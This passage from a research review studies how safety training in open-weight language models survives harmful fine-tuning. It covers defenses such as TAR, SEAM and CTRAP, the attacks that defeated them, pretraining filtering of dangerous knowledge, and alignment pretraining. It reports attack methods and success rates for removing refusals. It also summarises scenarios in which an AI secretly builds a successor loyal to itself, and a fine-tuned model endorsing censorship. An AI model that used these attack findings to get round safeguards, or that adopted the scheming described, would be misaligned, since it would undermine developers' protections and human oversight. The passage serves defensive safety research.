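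*Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models, did include a control for general experience. It trained models on one language and then switched them to another, to imitate the experience of children adopted abroad. It reports that models whose first language was German relearned it in 12.8 percent fewer steps than models that had started with English. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers. This supports the idea that a lost skill leaves usable traces, though the saving was modest and the models had learned speech sounds rather than safe behavior.

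If the effect holds for alignment, a developer can't judge a realigned model's durability from its behavior alone. The model may pass every test and still become misaligned again with less bad data than a model that was never misaligned. The same effect helps a developer whose model loses its refusals by accident, because restoring them should take less training than installing them did. This could partly explain why Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to repair a chat model.

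### Five rounds of misalignment and realignment

On public platforms, different people may misalign and realign the same model several times. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ways of misaligning and realigning four open chat models, then repeated the cycle on one of them. They tested safety with 1,900 harmful questions, counting an answer as unsafe if at least two of three AI judges did. Their utility score is the average accuracy on four benchmarks covering knowledge, math, reading and common sense.

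The table compares two ways of misaligning a model with the same 390 harmful questions. One trains an ordinary adapter on harmful answers. The other, ORPO, also trains the model to give the harmful answer a higher probability than a refusal.

| Model | Unsafe answers, original | Adapter | ORPO | Utility, original | Adapter | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1% | 73.6% | 75.8% | 76.4 | 67.7 | 77.1 |
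| Mistral-7B | 53.1% | 78.1% | 77.4% | 66.4 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 24.8% | 75.4% | 69.0% | 78.2 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2% | 8.9% | 79.6% | 77.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

After ORPO training, Gemma gives more unsafe answers than any other model and loses 1.4 points of utility, although its other results make it look durable. On Llama, the two methods removed about the same amount of safety, but only the ordinary adapter reduced utility. Much of that loss occurred because about 22 percent of Llama's answers on the reading benchmark no longer followed the required format after adapter training, so the benchmark couldn't score them correctly.

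Realignment could cause a larger loss of utility. In one case, Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary adapter to realign a Llama model that a milder method had barely misaligned, and its utility fell from 77.5 to 55.8. DPO, the most effective realignment method, also noticeably lowered Llama's utility. Gemma's utility stayed fairly stable, so the loss depends on the model and the method as well as on the change in safety.

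The researchers misaligned and realigned Llama-3.1-8B five times with ORPO, merging each adapter into the weights before training the next. Utility declined modestly over the five rounds. In later rounds, misalignment produced fewer unsafe answers than before, and realignment left more unsafe answers than before. The same thing happened when the researchers realigned the model on the misalignment data with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, so even training on exactly opposite preferences didn't return the model to its earlier state.

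With a weaker realignment dataset of 500 examples, the first repair lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 74 to 63 percent. In later rounds the share settled at about 77 percent, and neither kind of training changed it much.

These results seem to conflict with faster relearning. If past misalignment made a model easier to misalign, the same harmful training should have had at least as much effect each time. But Huang and colleagues measured how quickly a model changed from a matched starting point, while Zhang and colleagues measured where it ended up after a fixed amount of training. A model could change faster at first and still not reach its earlier extreme, especially if leftover changes from previous rounds interfere with new ones. Testing the model throughout each round would show whether this happens.

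The gradual loss of utility suggests that repeated cycles do some general damage, although the evidence comes from one model and one training method. An attacker could avoid that damage by starting again from the original weights, as long as they are still available to download.

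## Links built on purpose: models designed to lose capability when safeguards are removed

If safety and capability merely co-occur in a model, a developer can try to link them deliberately. In the linear example, this means shrinking the angle between two directions that started out perpendicular. Anyone who then trained away the safeguards would also lose the capability that made the model worth attacking. This is hard to do without making the model worse for everyone else.

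### Self-destructing models

The idea comes from Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted a released model to be no more useful for a chosen harmful task than a network with random weights, so that an attacker would gain nothing by starting from it. They define the attacker's advantage as:

advantage = (best score starting from the released model) − (best score starting from random weights)

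Both scores use the same number of training examples and the same budget for trying out settings. A perfect defense reduces the advantage to zero or below.

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), is based on meta-learning, which adjusts a network's starting weights according to how well the network performs after further training. Researchers normally use meta-learning to make a network learn faster, but MLAC uses it to make one task harder to learn. Each round has two parts:

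1. **Inner loop:** a copy of the model trains on the harmful task for K steps, as an attacker's copy would.
2. **Outer loop:** the method measures the copy's loss on the harmful task after each step. It then changes the original weights to make those losses higher, while keeping the loss on a desired task low.

If Lₖ is the harmful-task loss after k steps, the original weights are trained to minimize:

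(loss on desired task) − (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K) / K

Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies with gender-neutral pronouns. They wanted the model to identify each person's profession but resist learning the harmful task of identifying their gender, a stand-in for a government using AI to pick out members of a persecuted group. Even when simulated attackers could try 50 combinations of settings, the protected model learned to identify gender hardly better than a random network did, and it could still identify professions. The defense had no apparent effect without the inner loop. With 16 simulated steps in that loop, the model resisted attackers who trained for up to 1,000 steps.

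The experiment covers one small model and one harmful task that the defender knew in advance. It measured whether the model could learn to identify gender, but not whether the attempt ruined its ability to identify professions, so it didn't test self-destruction, despite the name. MLAC blocks a skill rather than creating a coupling, in which learning that skill would damage the model's other abilities.

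### TAR: simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a similar method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their defense, TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks of up to 64 steps. It looks for weights θ that minimize:

λ₁ × average of L_tamper(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

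Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average is over different attacks. The first term is low if the safeguard survives. The second term is low if the model still predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text have barely changed. The two λ values set the balance between durability and usefulness.

For refusals, L_tamper is the DPO loss, which is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. For dangerous knowledge, TAR rewards high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over the possible tokens. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried maximizing the attacker's loss, but it rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and soon fell again. Rewarding entropy kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack.

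They tested the knowledge version with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25 percent on average. The scores after attack are averages over 24 to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of which ran for 500 steps.

| Subject | WMDP, no defense | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | General knowledge, no defense → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
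| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The best of the other defenses Tamirisa and colleagues tested on biosecurity averaged 61.3 percent after the attacks, so TAR was a large improvement. But durability depends on the most successful attack rather than the average one, and they acknowledge that TAR held up less reliably against attacks that used adapters or some unfamiliar learning rates. TAR also weakened the model considerably even before any attack, lowering its general knowledge score by 10.6 points on average.

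TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. The defense also lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3.

The current TAR paper makes weaker claims than its first version, whose defense Qi and colleagues had defeated by changing the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the problem to a software bug that ignored their chosen seeds, so their tests had reused data orders from TAR's training. After fixing the bug, they found that TAR consistently resisted fine-tuning for 500 steps, but its resistance varied at 1,000.

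TAR's objective has no term for making a model lose general capability under attack, but the method seems to cause some loss. In cases where dangerous knowledge stayed low after an attack, general knowledge was low too, whereas many of the other defended models kept their general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because they see preserving the model as the attacker's responsibility. But a legitimate customer could also damage the model if their fine-tuning data happened to contain some of the restricted material. Harmless data seemed safe. Fine-tuning the biosecurity version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 percent and its WMDP score by only two points.

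### SEAM: opposing gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, build the coupling directly into the loss. Their method, SEAM, compares two gradients: g_harm, for the loss on harmful answers, and g_benign, for the loss on ordinary answers. It minimizes:

L_unlearn + α × L_refuse + β × cos(g_harm, g_benign)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Minimizing it therefore pushes the gradients toward opposite directions. Harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction opposite to g_harm, so if both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.5, a step of size 0.1 raises the loss on ordinary answers by about 0.05.

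The other terms support this one. L_unlearn makes harmful answers less likely from the start, so an attacker has to train longer and damages the model more. L_refuse teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which also turned out to be necessary for keeping it useful.

Minimizing the cosine exactly would require calculating how each gradient changes with every weight. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this would take a matrix with 49 quintillion entries. SEAM avoids computing that matrix by comparing gradients at slightly different weights.

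Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, mainly Llama-2-7B. They counted an attack as successful if the model's harmfulness score rose above 10 percent while its average on four capability benchmarks stayed above 30 percent. They report that none of the attacks in their main test succeeded. When they removed the cosine term, harmful fine-tuning no longer reduced capability much, which is good evidence that the term creates the coupling.

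In another test, they trained the defense on seven categories of harm and attacked it with data from the others, at five learning rates:

| Attack | Harmfulness, no defense | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Lowest learning rate | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Second | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| Third | 79.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Fourth | 79.6% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
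| Highest | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The stronger attacks ruined the model. The coupling between safety and capability was weakest under the mildest attack, which made the model somewhat more harmful and left its capability almost intact. That result narrowly meets the researchers' own definition of a successful attack.

SEAM reportedly reduces ordinary performance only slightly. Average capability fell from 51.6 to 50.8 percent, and accuracy after fine-tuning on grade-school math fell from 18.8 to 17.3 percent. SEAM also resisted the harmful data when harmful examples made up a fifth of an otherwise ordinary dataset. Its harmfulness score reached 9.5 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for the undefended model, and its capability didn't change.

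### CTRAP: a trap one step away

The collapse trap in *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is meant for companies that sell fine-tuning. The attacker it considers can upload harmful data but can't choose the training settings or access the weights directly, and so has much less control than someone who has downloaded the model.

CTRAP defines collapse as predicting one fixed token, such as "error", whatever text came before. The collapse loss is the average of −log p(error), so it is low when the model has collapsed. During safety training, CTRAP minimizes:

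L_align(θ) + λ × L_collapse(θ − α × g_harm)

The expression in the second pair of brackets gives the weights after one harmful training step of size α. CTRAP therefore looks for a model that behaves well at its current weights but breaks down if training moves them in a harmful direction. Ordinary fine-tuning should move the weights in other directions and not trigger the breakdown.

Yi and colleagues trained three models on 100 to 500 harmful examples. The table shows the share of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful, averaged over the dataset sizes.

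| Model | No defense | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 22.4% | 1.5% |

Ordinary customization worked about as well with the defense as without it. Averaged across the three models, accuracy after fine-tuning was 0.7 points higher on one classification task, 0.7 points lower on another and unchanged on grade-school math. The defense made safety training 2.8 times slower, but a company would need to do that training only once.

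The averages do not show that Gemma's share of harmful answers rose with more training, from 2.5 percent after 300 examples to 7.2 percent after 400 and 11.3 percent after 500, when the experiment ended. If the model were collapsing further with each harmful example, it should have become less able to give harmful answers.

It's also unclear how well the training curves support the proposed mechanism. Yi and colleagues report that the collapse loss rises during harmful fine-tuning and take this as a sign that the trap was triggered, but by their definition the loss should fall as a model collapses. They may have plotted a different quantity. A sample answer in which the attacked model writes "error" over and over is better evidence.

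### Tests by other researchers

TamperBench tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defenses' developers had released, and none withstood every modification while staying useful. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12, to about 0.76. But Hossain and colleagues found that even before they modified the released TAR model, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

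This makes even the 0.12 hard to interpret. An attack within TamperBench's limit on lost accuracy could leave the TAR model with an accuracy of about 0.16, not far above guessing, so its harmful answers may be of little practical use. Honest users would have the same problem, though, and a developer willing to accept that loss of accuracy could just release a weaker model.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models, using the settings each defense's developers recommended. TAR lowered the average score across malicious modifications from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two other defenses cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy below 0.10, but the average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70. With SDD, which is meant to degrade a model's answers during harmful fine-tuning, both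 chat models scored within 0.04 of their undefended versions.

The defenses did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was 2 percent harmful. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defenses against it. On Qwen3-8B, a defense called Booster then reduced the StrongREJECT score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but on the Llama-3-8B base model it reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR cut the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning usually reduced the loss of capability as well. After the full-strength attack, models protected by any version of either defense still scored 0.82 or higher. Such a defense might help a fine-tuning company worried about a few harmful examples in a customer's data, but it would do little to protect downloadable weights.

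TamperBench didn't test SEAM or CTRAP. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained SEAM and TAR versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After harmful fine-tuning, the SEAM model gave harmful answers to 73.4 percent of requests and the TAR model to 50.4 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for the undefended model. Even before any attack, SEAM had lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0 to 63.0 percent, and TAR to 47.4 percent. Kuo and colleagues used different training data from SEAM's developers, so their SEAM model may have been weaker than the original. Still, a defense that works only with its developers' data and settings would be of limited use.

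### Why an engineered link gives way

Each of these methods trains the model against a sample of possible changes. TAR simulates dozens of fine-tuning steps, CTRAP simulates one, and SEAM controls the slopes at the model's current weights. The losses don't require the link to hold for changes that the sample doesn't represent.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that a two-stage form of fine-tuning defeated an early version of TAR, so they added it to the simulated attacks used in training. The attack raised the biosecurity score to 58.7 percent when it was left out of training, compared with 29.7 percent when it was included. This supports their claim that developers can patch weaknesses, though they had to find this one first. Kuo and colleagues reported in May 2026 that defenses aimed at fine-tuning, including TAR and SEAM, can also fail against changes other than fine-tuning.

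Even within the directions that SEAM controls, the angle between the two gradients limits how strong the link is. In the linear example, a cosine of −0.9 between the gradients would correspond to an angle of about 26 degrees between safety and capability, and separating them would take only 2.3 times as much movement as when they are perpendicular. The angle can also change as an attacker moves the weights. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM held up in one test where the attacker also tried to preserve ordinary abilities, but they leave stronger attacks of this type to future work.

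Other defenses aim to slow harmful training rather than make it damage the model. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved that a developer can slow fine-tuning by changing how sharply the loss curves around the model's weights. They also proved that an attacker who knows enough about the defense can undo a broad class of such methods, including their own, with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. When they retested existing defenses, TAR held at only one of five learning rates. They think these methods are more promising for slowing accidental misuse than for stopping a determined attacker.

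Self-destruction also doesn't prevent further attempts, because an attacker who ruins one copy loses only the computing time and can start again from the released weights.

### What a convincing test would include

Developers often report that a defense withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers ran tests, the best defenses withstood several hundred, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. Better testing before publication could close much of that gap.

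In a convincing test, evaluators would state the attacker's budget in advance and search within it for the most effective settings for each type of attack. They would include attack types that weren't used to train the defense, and some that don't involve fine-tuning. The main reported result should be that of the most successful attack, rather than the average. People who didn't design the defense should run at least part of the search, because designers tend to test the weaknesses they already know about.

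Every attack also needs to be run with several random seeds. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with a newer defense, BECON, under two attacks. RepNoise looked better against both attacks with the first seed, but BECON looked better with each of the other two. Against one of the attacks, RepNoise's harmfulness score ranged from 9.6 to 46.2 depending only on the seed.

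The most informative test of a self-destruction claim would be a curve showing the highest harmfulness an attacker can reach at each level of remaining capability. A real coupling would lower the whole curve. A single heavy attack that ends in gibberish gives only one point on the curve, and gentler attacks may work better, as the weakest one did against SEAM. Capability should be measured on an absolute scale, so that a defense doesn't look better because its model was already damaged before the attack, and the measure should include abilities that matter for misuse.

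The defended model should be compared with an undefended model of similar capability, to check that the defense achieves more than releasing a weaker model would. The test should also measure what happens when honest users fine-tune the model on their own data, including data that accidentally contains a few harmful examples, because those examples could do more damage when the coupling is stronger.

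## Safety set during pretraining: missing knowledge and learned dispositions

TAR, SEAM and CTRAP all start from a model that has already learned what the developer wants to keep from attackers. A developer can also act earlier, during pretraining. One option is to withhold dangerous knowledge, so that the model lacks the dangerous capability and an attacker would have to teach it. The other is to add text that shapes the model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do with the capabilities it has. An attacker would then only have to change those dispositions.

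### Pretraining without the dangerous texts

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, with and without text related to biological threats. To filter out this text, they had a language model extract technical terms from papers on the subject. The strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. The milder filter passed such documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

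The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens, with more specialized text in the last 50 billion, and tested it on the WMDP biology questions that TAR's developers had used. A model can do well on these questions without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The researchers therefore used two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers separately compute the probability it assigns to each answer.

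| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then mild in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Mild throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the researchers scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they scored roughly ten points above guessing, either because they still knew something relevant or because the test still contained shortcuts. General performance hardly changed, and differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

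O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defenses added after pretraining. One of those defenses was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. We would expect this if the filtered models never learned the knowledge, because unrelated articles might revive suppressed knowledge but can't supply missing facts.

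Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier defenses, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such attack costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and suggest that the main obstacle may be the data. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and they think an attacker's data could cost tens of thousands of dollars. But they say that how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to its effect is not well understood.

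The filtered models did worse than the alternatives against one kind of attack, and only on multiple choice. This attack changes the model's activations at several layers as it reads the prompt, without changing its weights. The researchers tuned the changes on 32 other questions, which could hardly have taught the models much biology. Scores rose surprisingly far on multiple choice but not when the researchers scored the answers separately. They suspect the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which would make this a weakness of the test rather than the filter. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to this attack.

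Replacing the missing facts with false ones didn't help. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the papers with deliberate errors and mixed these versions into the last stage of pretraining. The filtered models' scores often rose, perhaps because the false texts still made them familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A model can use a fact it doesn't know if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Filtering had removed facts from the models, but they were still able and willing to use those facts when given them.

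Circuit breaking worked better here because it made the models worse at using such text, even when the text contained the answer. Combining it with filtering therefore defended against more attacks than either method alone. But no combination worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

How much this matters depends on where the information comes from. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a text with a search tool, a person can too, so the model may add little. But a more capable model could still help by explaining and combining sources that a novice would struggle to understand.

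### Filtering single tokens

When a long, useful article contains one dangerous paragraph, a developer who filters whole documents has to either discard the article or let the model learn from the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead use a classifier to label each token. One version of their method keeps the unwanted tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them, and the other replaces them with a blank.

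Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving related knowledge of biology. They measured success by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with blanks predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but not in more distant subjects.

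Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, because an unfiltered model's medical knowledge improves quickly with size, while a filtered model has little to learn from.

The factor of 7,000 describes how much knowledge is missing. To measure how hard that knowledge is to restore, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared the filtered models with one treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal representations of a chosen subject. At the largest size, the model trained with blanks needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model. The model that had read the unwanted tokens needed 3 times as many, and the one with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. Token filtering with blanks is clearly more durable than unlearning, but by a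 much smaller factor than the 7,000 figure suggests.

A model without medical knowledge can still learn to recognize and refuse medical questions, depending on how that knowledge was filtered out. Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, the model trained with blanks refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

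The researchers' explanation is that a filtered model only has to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar material. Consistent with this, the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology text from infectious disease text. A developer can therefore combine missing knowledge with refusals, at least if the refusals don't need to be precise. The experiment didn't test how durable those refusals are.

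### What it costs to regain a lost ability

A protein language model treats a protein's sequence of amino acids as text and learns to predict the missing ones. Biologists use such models to predict how mutations will affect a protein. Developers usually release the models' weights, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues tested this precaution by training models from scratch with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

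As in language models, filtering had a larger effect at larger sizes. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 among models trained without viral proteins. Predictions for mutations in other proteins improved equally with size, with or without the filter.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table shows how much computation was enough, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations each). The costs use the study's assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour.

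| Parameters | Predicting viral sequences | Cost | Predicting effects of mutations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 | Under 0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | Under 0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 | $16–23 |

Larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning, but they also had a wider gap to close and needed more computation for each token. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. From 650 million to 3 billion parameters, the cost of recovering sequence prediction rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, restoring a model 100 times as large as the largest one tested would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. Two model sizes are too few for a reliable forecast, but a price in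 that range would deter hobbyists more than organizations.

Every model recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion it had seen in pretraining. That share grew with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it shrank. The two results may not conflict, because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. A smaller share of more data could still be a larger number of tokens.

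Recovery did little damage to the model's other knowledge. At 650 million parameters, fine-tuning closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 in the loss on viral proteins and raised the loss on other proteins by only 0.011 to 0.026. If the filter had coupled safety to capability, restoring the viral knowledge should have done much more damage. Filtering makes a capability harder to obtain, but it doesn't tie that capability to good conduct. Someone who restores the capability gets a model that is about as good as before at everything else, and the restored knowledge doesn't make the model more likely to refuse to use it.

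These costs don't include finding and preparing the data, which is easy for proteins because most of the sequences are public. A developer who wants a filter to last may therefore also need to control who can get the data it removes.

### What honest users lose

Knowledge that could help someone cause harm often has good uses too, and a model that lacks it can't help with them. One of the six topics in WMDP's biology questions is viral vectors, which doctors use to deliver genes in gene therapy. Rathi and Radford use medical knowledge as a stand-in for harmful knowledge, and a model without it can't answer a patient's or nurse's medical questions. Benchmarks of general knowledge mostly don't measure this loss, because it affects a small group of specialists.

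Filtering can also remove capabilities other than the ones a developer most wants to withhold. In the protein study's largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78 percent of the decline in predicting viral sequences among virus families with enough test data. The correlation for predicted mutation effects fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Most of the decline in sequence prediction involved human viruses that the researchers hadn't classed as pathogens of concern. The filter seems to have removed what the models would otherwise have been best at.

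A more careful filter doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Safe Data* with a small model and an invented world of drugs and their effects. In this world, asking what a drug does is legitimate, even if the answer is heart failure, but asking which drug causes heart failure counts as harmful.

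When the researchers removed only the texts that answered harmful questions directly, the model still gave harmful answers 43.2 percent of the time after benign fine-tuning. It had evidently learned enough from descriptions of side effects to work backward to harmful answers. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought harmful answers close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. Some of that drop was unavoidable because some legitimate questions were about side effects. The numbers apply only to this invented world, but real warnings and instructions for harm also often depend on the same facts.

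A company that keeps its weights private can reduce the drawbacks of filtering. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the filtered model to the public and a full version to trusted users, which wouldn't require training the second model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database that adds the missing facts to the prompt. This takes advantage of a weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use facts supplied in the prompt. Neither approach helps researchers who rely on a downloadable model.

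### Texts about well-behaved AI

Filtering seems to work much less well on dispositions than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from an earlier project that had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data, and found that they didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They tentatively suggest that specialized facts appear in only a small part of the training data, whereas a model can be rude or willing to help with a crime without knowing anything precise, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

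The alternative is to add text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns how an AI behaves from the text about AI in its training data. They wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own. For 2,671 scenarios, they had language models write thousands of articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a similar choice. The AI chooses well in some of these texts and badly in others. They included no texts for the remaining scenarios, to check whether the effect carried over to them.

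They then compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The added texts made up about 1 percent of the training data. All four models had the same post-training, and the scores after post-training use a system prompt that calls the model helpful, honest and harmless. Each score is the share of misaligned choices.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training, scenarios with texts | Before, other scenarios | After post-training, scenarios with texts | After, other scenarios |
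|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Texts about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Texts about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Training on texts about aligned AI had a large effect, which carried over to scenarios the texts didn't cover and persisted through post-training. After post-training, the rates without the system prompt were 13 percent for the model trained on these texts and 35 percent for the ordinary model.

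The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned option 50 percent of the time, so the rates of 45 and 51 percent may reflect no preference. But when Tice and colleagues added texts about misaligned AI only in the last 1 percent of training, the rate before post-training reached 73.5 percent, so such texts can teach a bad disposition.

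Oddly, the model that had read about misaligned AI throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model, possibly because early exposure made the bad behavior easier to target in post-training. When the bad texts came only at the end of pretraining, the misalignment rate was still 43 percent after post-training. Good texts worked about as well at the end as throughout, with a rate of 9 percent either way, so developers can apply the method to an existing base model. This result also makes it doubtful that the disposition lasts because the model acquired it early.

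Post-training alone can reach similar rates. OLMo-2-7B, a different developer's model trained without these texts, chose the misaligned option 7.7 percent of the time with the same system prompt. Tice and colleagues' own post-training was simpler, and its safety examples dealt mostly with harmful requests rather than scheming or power-seeking. More targeted post-training might therefore bring the ordinary model's rate below 34 percent.

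The added texts lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks from 49 to 45 percent when spread throughout pretraining, and to 47 percent when added late. Some of this loss may be chance, because each model was trained only once. The loss also varied across benchmarks. On an easy science test, for example, the score fell from 85 to 74 percent when the texts were spread throughout, and to 83 percent when they were added late.

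### Benign training and bad training

Tice and colleagues continued training their finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates of misaligned choices stayed close to where post-training had left them, so the differences between the models remained. The ordinary model is the most informative case because post-training had lowered its rate from 45 to 34 percent. The rate stayed near 34 percent, although elasticity predicts that it would move back toward 45.

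This was a lot of training, but the data was similar to what the models had already seen, and none of it trained them toward worse conduct. The multiple-choice questions came from the models' own pretraining, and the programs came from a collection much like the one used in post-training. The test also measured choices between two written options, not refusals, so we can't compare it directly with the experiments in which 100 ordinary examples destroyed a chat model's safety.

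The effect was very different when the researchers fine-tuned the same four models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All of them developed emergent misalignment, and none of the pretraining datasets consistently gave better protection than the others. One model pretrained on millions of texts about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The disposition learned in pretraining lasted when later training didn't work against it, but developers couldn't count on it to survive a deliberate attempt to change it, or even accidental training on bad advice.

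### Safety verdicts inside the pretraining text

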